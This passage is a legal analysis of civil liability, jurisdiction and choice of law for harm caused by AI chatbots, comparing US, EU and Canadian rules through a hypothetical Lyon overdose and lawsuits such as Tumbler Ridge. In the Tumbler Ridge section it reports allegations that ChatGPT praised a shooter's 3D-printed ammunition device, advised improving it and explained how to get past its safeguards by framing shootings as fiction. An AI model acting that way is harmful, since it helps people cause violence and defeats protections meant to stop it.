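The case most like the one in Lyon concerns a Chinese woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They sued in California, as did a Canadian mother whose daughter killed herself (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*).

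None of the rulings in these cases appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, but only because a related state case might not settle every issue, Courthouse News reported. The same month a judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing (Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). This emergency order shows that a civil court can act before it decides who is at fault.

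### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree, claimants can't rely on strict liability and have to prove negligence. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees a large group of social media cases in Los Angeles, ruled that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

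Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia complained about the app's design, but not so far as she complained about the ideas it expressed. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, but much harder to apply to a model that gives the wrong dose, because the harm comes from the words themselves.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book to decide what was safe to eat. The court reasoned that product liability covers physical objects rather than ideas, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. It treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated like the charts. The company in the Lyon example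 is also in a weaker position than the publisher, because the publisher had not written the book.

### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including the public's right to receive it. Character Technologies argued that this barred Garcia's entire suit. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI model.

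FIRE, a free-speech organisation, says the ruling breaks with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. The objection is reasonable because people read a chatbot's answers much as they read a book, and a government that could freely punish those answers could control what people learn. But treating the output as speech would not block every claim, since American law already allows some claims over words, including defamation and fraud. A court could also treat an answer about a drug dose more like a pharmacist's advice than a political pamphlet.

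In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a separate defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so it protects a forum whose user posts a wrong dose. A chatbot's developer will find it harder to use, because the statute defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it, and the developer's own model composed the answer. The developer could reply that the model only rearranges other people's writing from its training data. That argument seems weak if the dose appears nowhere in that data, and stronger if the chatbot quotes a website accurately.

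Even for social media companies, Section 230 does not block every claim. According to Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, Kuhl has let claims about platform design proceed if they don't try to hold a company liable for "allowing that content to exist". She rejected Meta's Section 230 argument again shortly before a jury trial (Kuhl (2026), in *Minute Order*). A chatbot company that loses the argument about who created the text could therefore face claims over both design and content.

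### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new definition of "product" includes software, and the directive's preamble confirms that this covers AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

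Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it keeps learning after release. A company that puts its own name on another firm's model counts as a manufacturer, and the model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. Contract terms can't exclude this liability, and national law can't cap it. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

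Claimants usually know much less than the manufacturer about how a product works. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes the new right to evidence as the directive's most significant innovation. Once a claimant shows that her case is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

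The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

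A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on the defence merely because it never looked for the defect. For a hosted model, the relevant period lasts as long as the company controls the product, so later discoveries count against it.

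The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. It does not cover financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that acts for a bank's customer. If the agent makes a bad payment, the customer has to claim under their contract or other national law.

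It is unsettled in Europe too whether a false statement makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive's preamble keeps this distinction and says that information is not a product. A claimant could answer that a chatbot that invents a dose has malfunctioned, whereas the newspaper carried text as it was meant to. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise the directive would cover language models but exclude most of the harm they do.

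Which EU rules apply also depends on when a product was released. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the new rules as covering products marketed after 9 December 2026, but a correction published in May changed this to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. A new model released in January 2027 would clearly fall under the new rules, but an update to an existing model might not, unless it changed the model substantially.

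Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it is unclear how many of the 27 have finished. A delay would matter because claimants cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses out may have a claim against the state.

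### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have left national negligence law in place and made it easier to use against AI companies. A court could have ordered disclosure about a high-risk AI system, in some cases before the victim sued. If the claimant proved that the company broke a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

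It differed from the Product Liability Directive mainly in scope. It could have helped people whose losses product law doesn't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system, wherever national law compensates that kind of harm. It could also have helped businesses, whereas the Product Liability Directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation.

European politicians are debating AI liability again because AI agents have caused damage during testing. The Product Liability Directive is little help in these cases. Under it, a company is not liable for a product it never placed on the market, and the directive does not compensate companies, which have been most of the victims. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between developers and deployers in the interview *Is Europe Ready for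 Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In October, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, and one Green wanted it to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). However, the AI Act does not provide compensation for victims.

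### Why victims sue in the United States

Differences in procedure can matter more to a family than differences in what they must prove.

| | California | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the lawyer work for a share of the winnings? | Yes, often a third or more | Only as a bonus on top of a basic fee | Only in limited cases |
| Evidence before trial | Broad: internal documents, and questioning of witnesses under oath | Specific items that a judge orders | Specific items that a judge orders |
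| Who decides a claim for injury | Usually a jury, if either side wants one | Judges | Judges |
| Punitive damages | Yes, for malice, oppression or fraud | No | No |
| Caps on compensation | None in most injury cases; medical malpractice is an exception | None | None in ordinary negligence claims; the 1985 product rules allowed one |
| Who pays the winner's lawyer | Usually the winner | The loser pays an amount the judge thinks fair | The loser, at rates fixed by law |

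A family with no savings can sue in California at little financial risk, because if they lose, their lawyer gets nothing and they don't normally have to pay the company's lawyers. In Germany, the same family might have to pay both their own lawyer and the company's if they lost.

The possible awards differ just as much. A French or German court would compensate the family for lost financial support, but for grief it would normally award each close relative tens of thousands of euros in France and around €10,000 in Germany. A Californian jury can't award money for grief as such, but it can put whatever value it thinks reasonable on the loss of a husband's or father's companionship. Judges can reduce excessive awards, and some other US states cap them.

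Disclosure may be the largest advantage of suing in the United States, where a claimant whose suit survives the first challenge can demand test reports, internal messages and the sworn testimony of engineers. The EU directive narrows the gap, but a European claimant must first show that her case is plausible and then justify what she asks for. England is between the two, with fairly broad disclosure but almost no juries in injury cases.

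### Claiming damages in a criminal trial

French and German victims have another way to get evidence. In France, a victim or a dead victim's relatives can join a prosecution as a *partie civile* (civil party) and ask the criminal court for compensation. If the prosecutor declines to act, or has done nothing for three months, they can usually ask an investigating judge to open a case. That judge can order searches and appoint experts, and the civil party's lawyer can read the file and request further steps.

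French companies can be guilty of involuntary homicide through simple negligence, so the family in Lyon could use this route against the company itself. They might receive compensation even if the company were acquitted, because a French criminal court can still award damages under civil rules when the alleged offence was unintentional. The Paris court that acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 still found them liable to the families under those rules. However, the process can be slow. Those families waited 17 years for a conviction, which the companies are still contesting.

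Germany has a similar procedure, called *Adhäsionsverfahren*, but a victim can use it only against the accused, here the manager, not the company. Judges can also leave a complicated claim to the civil courts. In a negligent homicide case, the victim's relatives can still join the prosecution, and their lawyer can normally see the file. They can then use the police's findings to sue the company in a civil court.

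Making simple negligence a crime therefore helps claimants as well as prosecutors, because the state can search for evidence that a German or French family could not easily demand. American families rarely have this help when simple negligence causes a death, but they need it less because civil disclosure in the United States is so broad.

### The Lyon claim under both systems

Suppose first that a Californian court hears the family's claim and applies Californian law. In version A, the family must show that a careful developer would have tested for dosing errors. Like the German prosecutor, they would also face the difficulty that a test might have missed so rare an error. To meet the civil standard of proof, they would need to show that careful developers test more than about 2,300 dosing conversations, the number that gives an even chance of finding an error. They would do better to argue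 that the company should have blocked dosing questions or warned users, since everyone in the industry knew that chatbots invent facts. The product claim, if the court allows it, also avoids the problem because it concerns the chatbot's safety rather than the missing tests.

In version B, the test report makes negligence much easier to prove. It also makes punitive damages possible, if the family has clear and convincing evidence that a senior manager consciously disregarded people's safety. The low error rate would help the company contest punitive damages, particularly if the manager had ordered a repair.

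Suppose that French law applies, that France has implemented the directive and that the company released the model after 8 December 2026. If the court accepts that a wrong answer can be a defect, version A is no longer the weaker case. The company's failure to test is irrelevant. Its ignorance of the error is also irrelevant, because a large enough test would have found it. A fatal overdose is a typical result of a wrong dose, so the court should presume causation. In version B the report would help to prove the defect, but the manager's knowledge would add little or nothing to the compensation, whereas it could multiply an American award.

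In both systems, the company could argue that the man was partly at fault for not asking a pharmacist, which could reduce the award. A general warning not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice would strengthen that argument, but less so if the company had advertised the chatbot for that purpose.

### Ford and PG&E in the civil courts

American law can treat the same design very differently in criminal and civil cases, as it did with the Ford Pinto. Two years before Ford's acquittal in Indiana, a Californian jury heard a case about another Pinto fire, which had killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981. The Californian jury had seen the kind of internal Ford documents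 that the Indiana judge largely excluded.

Civil claims can cost a company far more than a criminal fine. PG&E's criminal fine was about $3.5 million, but its settlement with the victims of the Paradise fire and several other fires was worth $13.5 billion, half of it in shares.

An AI company that has been careless, but not grossly so, therefore faces a greater risk of prosecution in Germany than in the US, but a greater risk from civil claims in the US. US law's generosity helps claimants only if they can find a lawyer, however. Lawyers paid a share of the award have good reason to take a case about a death but little reason to take one about a week's illness, so the EU's new rules may be more useful for small injuries.

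## Which country's courts can hear a claim?

The family of the man who died in Lyon can use American juries and disclosure only if an American court hears their case. The court first needs jurisdiction over the company. In the United States, Canada and many other common-law countries, a court that has jurisdiction may still decline a case if a foreign court is clearly better placed to hear it. This doctrine is called *forum non conveniens*. OpenAI has asked an Ontario court to leave one dispute to American courts, and a Californian court to leave another to the courts of British Columbia.

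### Suing a company at home or abroad

A claimant can nearly always sue a company in its home courts, wherever the harm happened. An American company is at home in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters, as the Supreme Court explained in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014). OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California courts have jurisdiction over it even when every victim is Canadian.

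Suing a foreign company is harder. US courts ask whether the company aimed its conduct at the state where the claimant is suing, and whether the claim is connected to that conduct. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-cutting machine injured a worker's hand in New Jersey. Its British maker had sold machines across the United States through a distributor in Ohio, but had not specifically targeted New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the claim.

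Online businesses may find that defence harder to use. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian alleged that Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online shops' checkouts, had secretly collected his data when he bought clothes on his phone. The federal appeals court that covers California let him sue there, even though Shopify treated Californians like everybody else. On that reasoning, a Chinese company that sells subscriptions to a hosted chatbot in California could probably be sued there. A company that only publishes a model for anyone to download has a better defence, because it may not know who runs the model or where.

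In the EU, the Brussels I bis regulation lets a claimant sue an EU company either in its home country or in the place "where the harmful event occurred". The EU's Court of Justice held in 1976 that this phrase covers both the place of the harmful act and the place of the damage. In that case, a French mine had put salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch nursery's plants, so the nursery could sue in either France or the Netherlands. Someone whose reputation is damaged online can claim all her losses in the country where she has the centre of her interests, which is usually where she lives.

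Most of the largest AI developers are not EU companies, so each member state mostly applies its own rules to decide whether its courts can hear claims against them. Some of those rules are generous to claimants. Article 14 of France's Civil Code, for example, allows a French citizen to sue a foreigner in France even if the dispute has no other connection with the country. German courts can hear some claims because the defendant has property in Germany, provided the dispute has a sufficient link with the country.

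Canadian courts require a "real and substantial connection" with the province. In injury cases, the claimant starts by proving one of four facts listed by Sookman (2025): the defendant lives in the province, the defendant carries on business there, the wrong took place there, or a contract connected with the dispute was made there. The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak. When a dangerous product hurts someone, the wrong generally takes place where the injury happens, if the maker could have foreseen the product's use there.

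In Canada, living in a province does not by itself entitle a claimant to sue a foreign company there. An Ontario family sued foreign companies over a water taxi accident in Venice, arguing that the credit card agreement behind the booking connected the case with Ontario. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that argument in its *Judgment on appeal* (2025). England is more generous to claimants, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court let a widow sue an Egyptian company over a car crash in Egypt because she had continued to suffer the consequences in England.

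The Venice case also affects claims against AI companies, which often divide their business among several legal entities. Staley, Woodin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo* that a claimant must now show a connection between the province and each defendant. A claimant cannot sue the whole corporate group just because one member sells subscriptions in Canada.

### Toronto Star v. OpenAI

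In late 2024 a group of Canadian news organisations, including the Globe and Mail, the public broadcaster CBC and the owner of the Toronto Star, sued OpenAI in Ontario, alleging that it had copied their articles to train its models. According to Carters, they accused OpenAI of infringing copyright, getting around technical protections on their websites, breaking the sites' terms of use and unjustly enriching itself.

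OpenAI replied that it had no premises and did no business in Ontario, and that it had collected the articles and trained the models elsewhere (The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025)). If the court did have jurisdiction, OpenAI wanted it to leave the case to an American court.

Justice Kimmel ruled on 7 November 2025 that Ontario's courts could hear the claims against six OpenAI companies, but not those against four others. At this stage the publishers needed only a "good arguable case", a low standard. She found three connections with Ontario.

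The first was OpenAI's business in Ontario. Its software had gathered material from Canadian websites, and the company had offered and advertised its services to people in Ontario, held trademarks there and made contracts with customers. Kimmel relied on an earlier case in which British Columbia courts had accepted jurisdiction over Google even though Google had no staff or servers in the province.

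The second connection was the alleged infringement. Kimmel thought it arguable that copying from websites in Ontario, or sending the results back to users there, infringed copyright in Ontario even if the training took place abroad. The third was contract, because the publishers' terms of use arguably bound a company that took material from their sites for commercial purposes.

Sookman criticises all three findings. On business, he says Kimmel overlooked Supreme Court rulings that require a physical presence in the province. On copyright, he says she overlooked Federal Court rulings under which only the place of copying matters. On contract, he says she did not examine whether OpenAI knew of or had accepted the terms.

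His objection about physical presence is serious because almost everything OpenAI did in Ontario was online. But if an online service can never carry on business in a province, a company could earn millions there without meeting that test. The copyright objection gained support when the Federal Court later threw out the authors' case against Meta. The publishers needed only one good connection, though, so a mistake about one of the three would not necessarily have changed the result.

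Kimmel also refused to leave the case to an American court. She thought "the fair and efficient working of the legal system" favoured letting Canadian authors bring such claims in Canada (quoted in Barrie 360). The Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026 (The Canadian Press), so the publishers can continue in Ontario. Press reports of the appeal don't make clear whether the appeal court accepted Kimmel's view of online business.

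In *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), the publishers' lawyers say the first ruling shows that foreign technology companies serving Canada can be sued there even for online conduct. A Canadian court may not need that reasoning for an injury claim. If a man in Toronto died from a dose a chatbot suggested, his family could argue that the wrong took place in Ontario, whether or not the company did business there.

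### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting could have made a similar argument in British Columbia, but they sued in California. The shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first one eight months before the attack. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

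Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits. On 2 September, lawyers announced another 30 on behalf of staff and students who had been at the school (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable, and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

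On 21 September, British Columbia announced that it was filing its own lawsuit against OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their staff's recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

The dispute is also about what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar. The magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. If the families can prove this, their case will no longer depend only on OpenAI's failure to warn anyone.

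By 2 September, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the suits so that courts in British Columbia could hear them instead. In November it also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre. A ruling on forum would only change where the claims are heard, but the First Amendment argument could defeat them if it succeeded.

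### Should a Californian court send the cases to Canada?

When a defendant raises *forum non conveniens*, an American judge first asks whether a foreign court could hear the case and offer an adequate remedy. If it could, the judge weighs each place's interest in the dispute and practical matters such as where the witnesses are. The judge normally gives less weight to a foreign claimant's decision to sue in the United States than to an American's.

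OpenAI's argument about evidence is fairly strong. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the victims, police officers, mental-health workers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot subpoena them. OpenAI needs some of these witnesses to argue that other people's failures contributed to the deaths, or that a warning would not have prevented the deaths.

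The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and they have to prove what those employees knew and why the company stayed silent. OpenAI would have to hand over its own documents in a Canadian lawsuit, but a Canadian court could not itself order former employees in California to attend. Either court could ask the other country's courts for help in questioning people, but that takes time and doesn't always succeed.

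OpenAI also says that local judges and jurors should decide the cases because they concern local policing, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel). British Columbia's decision to sue in California weakens this argument, because a government could be expected to object if a foreign court were intruding on its affairs. As a party, the province would also have to disclose relevant documents that it holds. Those would not include all the local evidence, because the RCMP, which investigated the shooting, is a federal force.

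The two places also differ in what families can recover. British Columbia's law compensates relatives for lost financial support and funeral costs, but not for grief. Parents rarely depend on a child's income, so a murdered pupil's parents might receive very little. An injured survivor could claim for pain and suffering, but Canada's Supreme Court capped such awards at C$100,000 in 1978, or more than C$450,000 after inflation. In California, parents can recover for the loss of a child's companionship, and most injury awards have no cap. But a Californian court that kept the cases might still apply British Columbia's rules on damages, because it would decide which law applies separately from whether to hear the cases.

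American judges give little weight to a difference of this kind. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the families of people killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller. Their representative admitted that she preferred American law because it was more generous. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to send the case to Scotland, and said that less favourable law matters only if the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to no remedy. The families in Tumbler Ridge must argue that recovering funeral costs is close to having no remedy.

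Two appeal decisions that bind federal judges in California reached opposite results. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), victims of a plane crash in New Zealand had sued the manufacturers in Arizona. The appeals court upheld the dismissal. New Zealand barred the victims from suing for damages, but its public accident scheme offered them compensation, and the court considered that sufficient. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), the same court let indigenous Peruvians sue an oil company in Los Angeles, where it then had its headquarters, over pollution in the Amazon. The court recognised California's interest in hearing claims by people harmed by Californian companies. A Californian group was also suing, which made the case harder to send to Peru.

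Canadian courts use the doctrine too. In April 2026 Ontario's Court of Appeal declined to hear claims of torture and other abuses at a Tanzanian mine owned by a subsidiary of Barrick Gold, a Canadian company. *Court of Appeal Summaries (April 6)* (Polyzogopoulos, 2026) reports that the main evidence and witnesses were in Tanzania and that an Ontario court could not compel them. OpenAI's problem is that the most disputed decision in its case, not to call the police, seems to have been made in California.

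The argument about witnesses gives OpenAI a realistic chance of moving the case, but the plaintiffs probably have the better argument for keeping it where it is. The most important conduct took place near the courthouse, and the government whose interests OpenAI invokes wants the case heard there.

A transfer could change the outcome because many claimants do not sue again abroad, even though American judges usually dismiss such cases on condition that the company accepts the foreign court's jurisdiction. The law professor David Robertson surveyed such dismissals in the 1980s and found that fewer than 4% of the cases reached trial in a foreign court. Many of the others settled, often for less. In the same decade, US judges sent the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster to India. The Tumbler Ridge families have Canadian lawyers and the province's support, so they would be more likely than most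 claimants to continue.

No ruling on OpenAI's request appears to have been reported by 5 December 2026. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs. OpenAI wanted to keep them secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation of the shooting. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, The Canadian Press reported. Her order applied a different legal test and doesn't decide the forum, but it suggests that she will want more than a general reference to Canadian interests.

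### Is OpenAI being inconsistent?

OpenAI has said that Ontario is the wrong place to hear claims by Canadian publishers, who sued at home, but that British Columbia is the right place to hear claims by Canadian victims, who sued abroad.

| | The publishers' case | The Tumbler Ridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claimants sued | Ontario | California |
| Where OpenAI wants the case | The United States | British Columbia |
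| Conduct in dispute | Collecting articles and training models | Failing to warn the police; the chatbot's answers |
| Main evidence in the US | How OpenAI gathered and used the articles | Staff reviews, internal messages, the chatbot's design |
| Main evidence in Canada | The publishers' websites, terms and losses | The shooting, and what police, schools and health workers did |
| OpenAI's main objection | The court has no jurisdiction | Another court is better placed |

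The two positions are legally compatible, because a company can deny that a court has power over it in one case and accept that court's power in another. British Columbia would also have a connection with the shooting whether or not OpenAI does business there, because people died in the province.

A trial about copying mostly needs OpenAI's and the publishers' records, which a court can make both sides produce, while a trial about the shooting needs evidence from many people who are not parties to the case. That is also a good reason to give the place of the harm more weight in the shooting case than in the copying case.

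Still, OpenAI emphasises whichever location helps it. Against the publishers, it relied on where its own conduct took place. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, that approach would point to California, where staff reviewed the account. In those cases, OpenAI instead emphasises where the victims were. In the motion quoted by MLex, it describes itself and its affiliates as companies that "happen to be headquartered" in California. Most companies in its position would argue this way, and a judge should decide each case on its own evidence.

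### When terms of service choose the court

Many companies try to settle this in advance with a forum clause, a term in the user agreement that names the courts where users must sue. American courts usually enforce these clauses, even against consumers. In 1991 the Supreme Court enforced one printed on a cruise ticket, so a couple from Washington State had to sue in Florida over an injury at sea.

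The company must first prove that the user agreed. For online terms, it must usually show that the user had reasonably clear notice of them and did something to accept. In August 2026, xAI tried to send a privacy suit by a user of its chatbot Grok from California to Texas. A federal judge refused, holding that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms containing the clause (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). The ruling concerns the design of those screens, so xAI could probably bind new users by making them tick a box beside a clear link to its terms.

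A forum clause is much less useful against people who never used the service. In another Californian case, four people say Grok produced sexualised images of them without their consent, and xAI wants to move that case to Texas as well, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A person does not agree to a service's terms when a stranger uploads their photograph. For the same reason, the terms Van Rootselaar accepted when she opened her account should not bind the people she shot.

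Outside the United States, a clause choosing the court may not bind a consumer even if she had clear notice of it. Under Brussels I bis, a clause agreed before a dispute generally cannot stop a consumer from suing in her home country if the business directed its activities there. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court refused to make a woman from British Columbia bring a privacy claim against Facebook in California, although she had accepted its terms. Judges gave weight to the unequal power of the company and its users and to the importance of privacy rights.

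### Where the family in Lyon could sue

The family could sue the American company in California, its home state, and probably in the state of its incorporation if that is different. They could also sue in France. The company is not based in the EU, so a French court would apply French rules, which allow a claim in the place where the victim suffered the damage. If the relatives are French, they could also rely on Article 14. French courts have no general doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, so the company could not ask the court in Lyon to step aside merely because most of the evidence is in California.

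If an Irish subsidiary of the company provided the chatbot to French users, the family could sue that subsidiary in Ireland or in Lyon under EU rules. They would need a claim against the subsidiary itself, for example that it put a defective product on the French market. A country that only housed one of the company's servers would be a poor place to sue, because it would have little connection with the company's decisions or the death.

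In California, the company would probably ask the judge to send the case to France. Its argument about witnesses would be weaker than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because most of the French evidence could come from the family, a doctor and some medical records. The evidence about the tests and the decision to release the model is in California, as are the conversation logs. The argument for keeping the case in California is even stronger in version B, where the manager's reasons matter a great deal. The company could still succeed, because the man lived and died in France, French courts offer his family a real remedy, and under *Piper* the judge should give little weight to the smaller awards there.

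If the man had agreed to a forum clause, it might affect any claim his family inherited from him. Relatives suing for their own losses would usually have a good argument that the clause did not bind them.

A family that wanted a large award and broad disclosure would start in California, and could turn to France if the Californian judge declined to hear the case. They would need to keep within the French time limit, or ask the Californian judge to make the company waive it. Suing first in Lyon would be simpler, but they might need an American court's help to collect from a company with no assets in France. European regulators have already had this difficulty with the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

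## Whose law does the court apply to the claim?

A court can decide the Lyon family's claim under another jurisdiction's law. A Californian jury can award damages under French law, and a French judge can hold a company liable under Californian law. Courts do this only in private claims, not in prosecutions.

When a court applies foreign law, that law usually determines what the family must prove, which defences the company has and which losses can be compensated, but the court keeps its own procedure. A French judge applying Californian law would still sit without a jury and would not order American-style disclosure.

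### How a European judge chooses

Courts in every EU country except Denmark follow the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II. Britain kept the Rome II rules after leaving the EU. Rome II can require a court to apply the law of any country, inside or outside the EU.

The judge first checks whether the parties have chosen a law (article 14). They can do so once the harm has happened. A choice made earlier counts only if all the parties are in business and freely negotiated it, so a company can't use its terms of service to choose the law for a consumer's injury claim. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that parties have made little use of article 14.

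If there is no valid choice and a product caused the harm, the judge turns to article 5. When the victim and the company live in the same country, that country's law applies. A company "lives" where it has its central administration or, if the harm arose from the work of a branch, where the branch is. Otherwise the judge takes the first of these countries in which somebody marketed the product:

1. the country where the victim lived when the damage occurred
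2. the country where the victim acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred

If the company could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market this product, or one like it, in that country, the law of the company's home country applies instead.

That exception will rarely help a company whose chatbot anybody can use online. Fossati, in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, notes that scholars read "marketed" broadly, to mean offered to the public. On that reading, a company markets a program in every country where people can download it, and the victim's home law will usually apply. Rome II does not define "product", but Fossati thinks the word can now include AI systems because the EU's new product liability directive covers software.

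Before applying Rome II, France and six other EU states have to consider an older treaty, the *Convention of 2 October 1973 on the Law Applicable to Products Liability*, drafted by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH). Fossati finds it uncertain whether the treaty covers software. The treaty excludes claims between a victim and whoever gave him the right to use the product. If the man in Lyon had signed up with the American company itself, the court would therefore apply Rome II. If he had signed up with an Irish subsidiary, the treaty might govern a claim against the American parent. Both Rome II and the treaty lead to French law, because he lived, obtained the chatbot and died in France.

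A court that does not regard the chatbot as a product will use the general rule in article 4, which applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, regardless of where the company acted or where indirect consequences were felt. In *Lazar* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that relatives' own suffering after a fatal road accident is an indirect consequence. French law would therefore still govern the grief claim of the man's daughter if she lived in Brussels. The exception for a shared home country applies here too, so a French court could apply Californian law to the claim of a tourist from Los Angeles who took a wrong dose in Lyon.

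Under both articles, the judge can choose another country's law if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with that country, for example through a contract between the parties.

The judge may then have to adjust the result. Under article 16, she still applies any rules of her own country that are binding whatever law governs the claim. Some scholars would count parts of the EU AI Act among these rules, although the Court of Justice defines the category narrowly. Under article 26, she can refuse to apply a foreign rule that is plainly incompatible with her country's public policy. The preamble mentions excessive punitive damages as a possible example.

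Under Article 17, the judge must take account, "as a matter of fact", of the safety rules in force where and when the company acted. If California required developers to test for dosing errors, a company that had not done so would look careless even under French law. A company that had followed every Californian rule could use that as evidence of care, but its liability would still depend on French law. Under the Hague treaty's slightly different rule, the judge may consider the safety rules of the country where the product entered the market.

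Rome II does not cover violations of privacy or damage to reputation. Lawmakers could not agree on a rule because countries balance free speech and reputation differently, so each country still applies its own rule. Germany, for instance, applies the law of the place where the defendant acted unless the victim chooses the law of the place where the harm occurred. If a chatbot falsely called an Austrian mayor a criminal, the applicable law could depend on which EU country he sued in.

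### California and Canada

California courts apply California law unless a party asks in time for another. If a party does, the court uses the three-step "governmental interest" test set out in the Supreme Court of California's *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). The court first asks whether the laws differ on the particular issue. If they do, it asks whether each state or country has a real interest in applying its own law to the case. If more than one does, it applies the law of the place whose interest would be harmed more if the court didn't apply its law.

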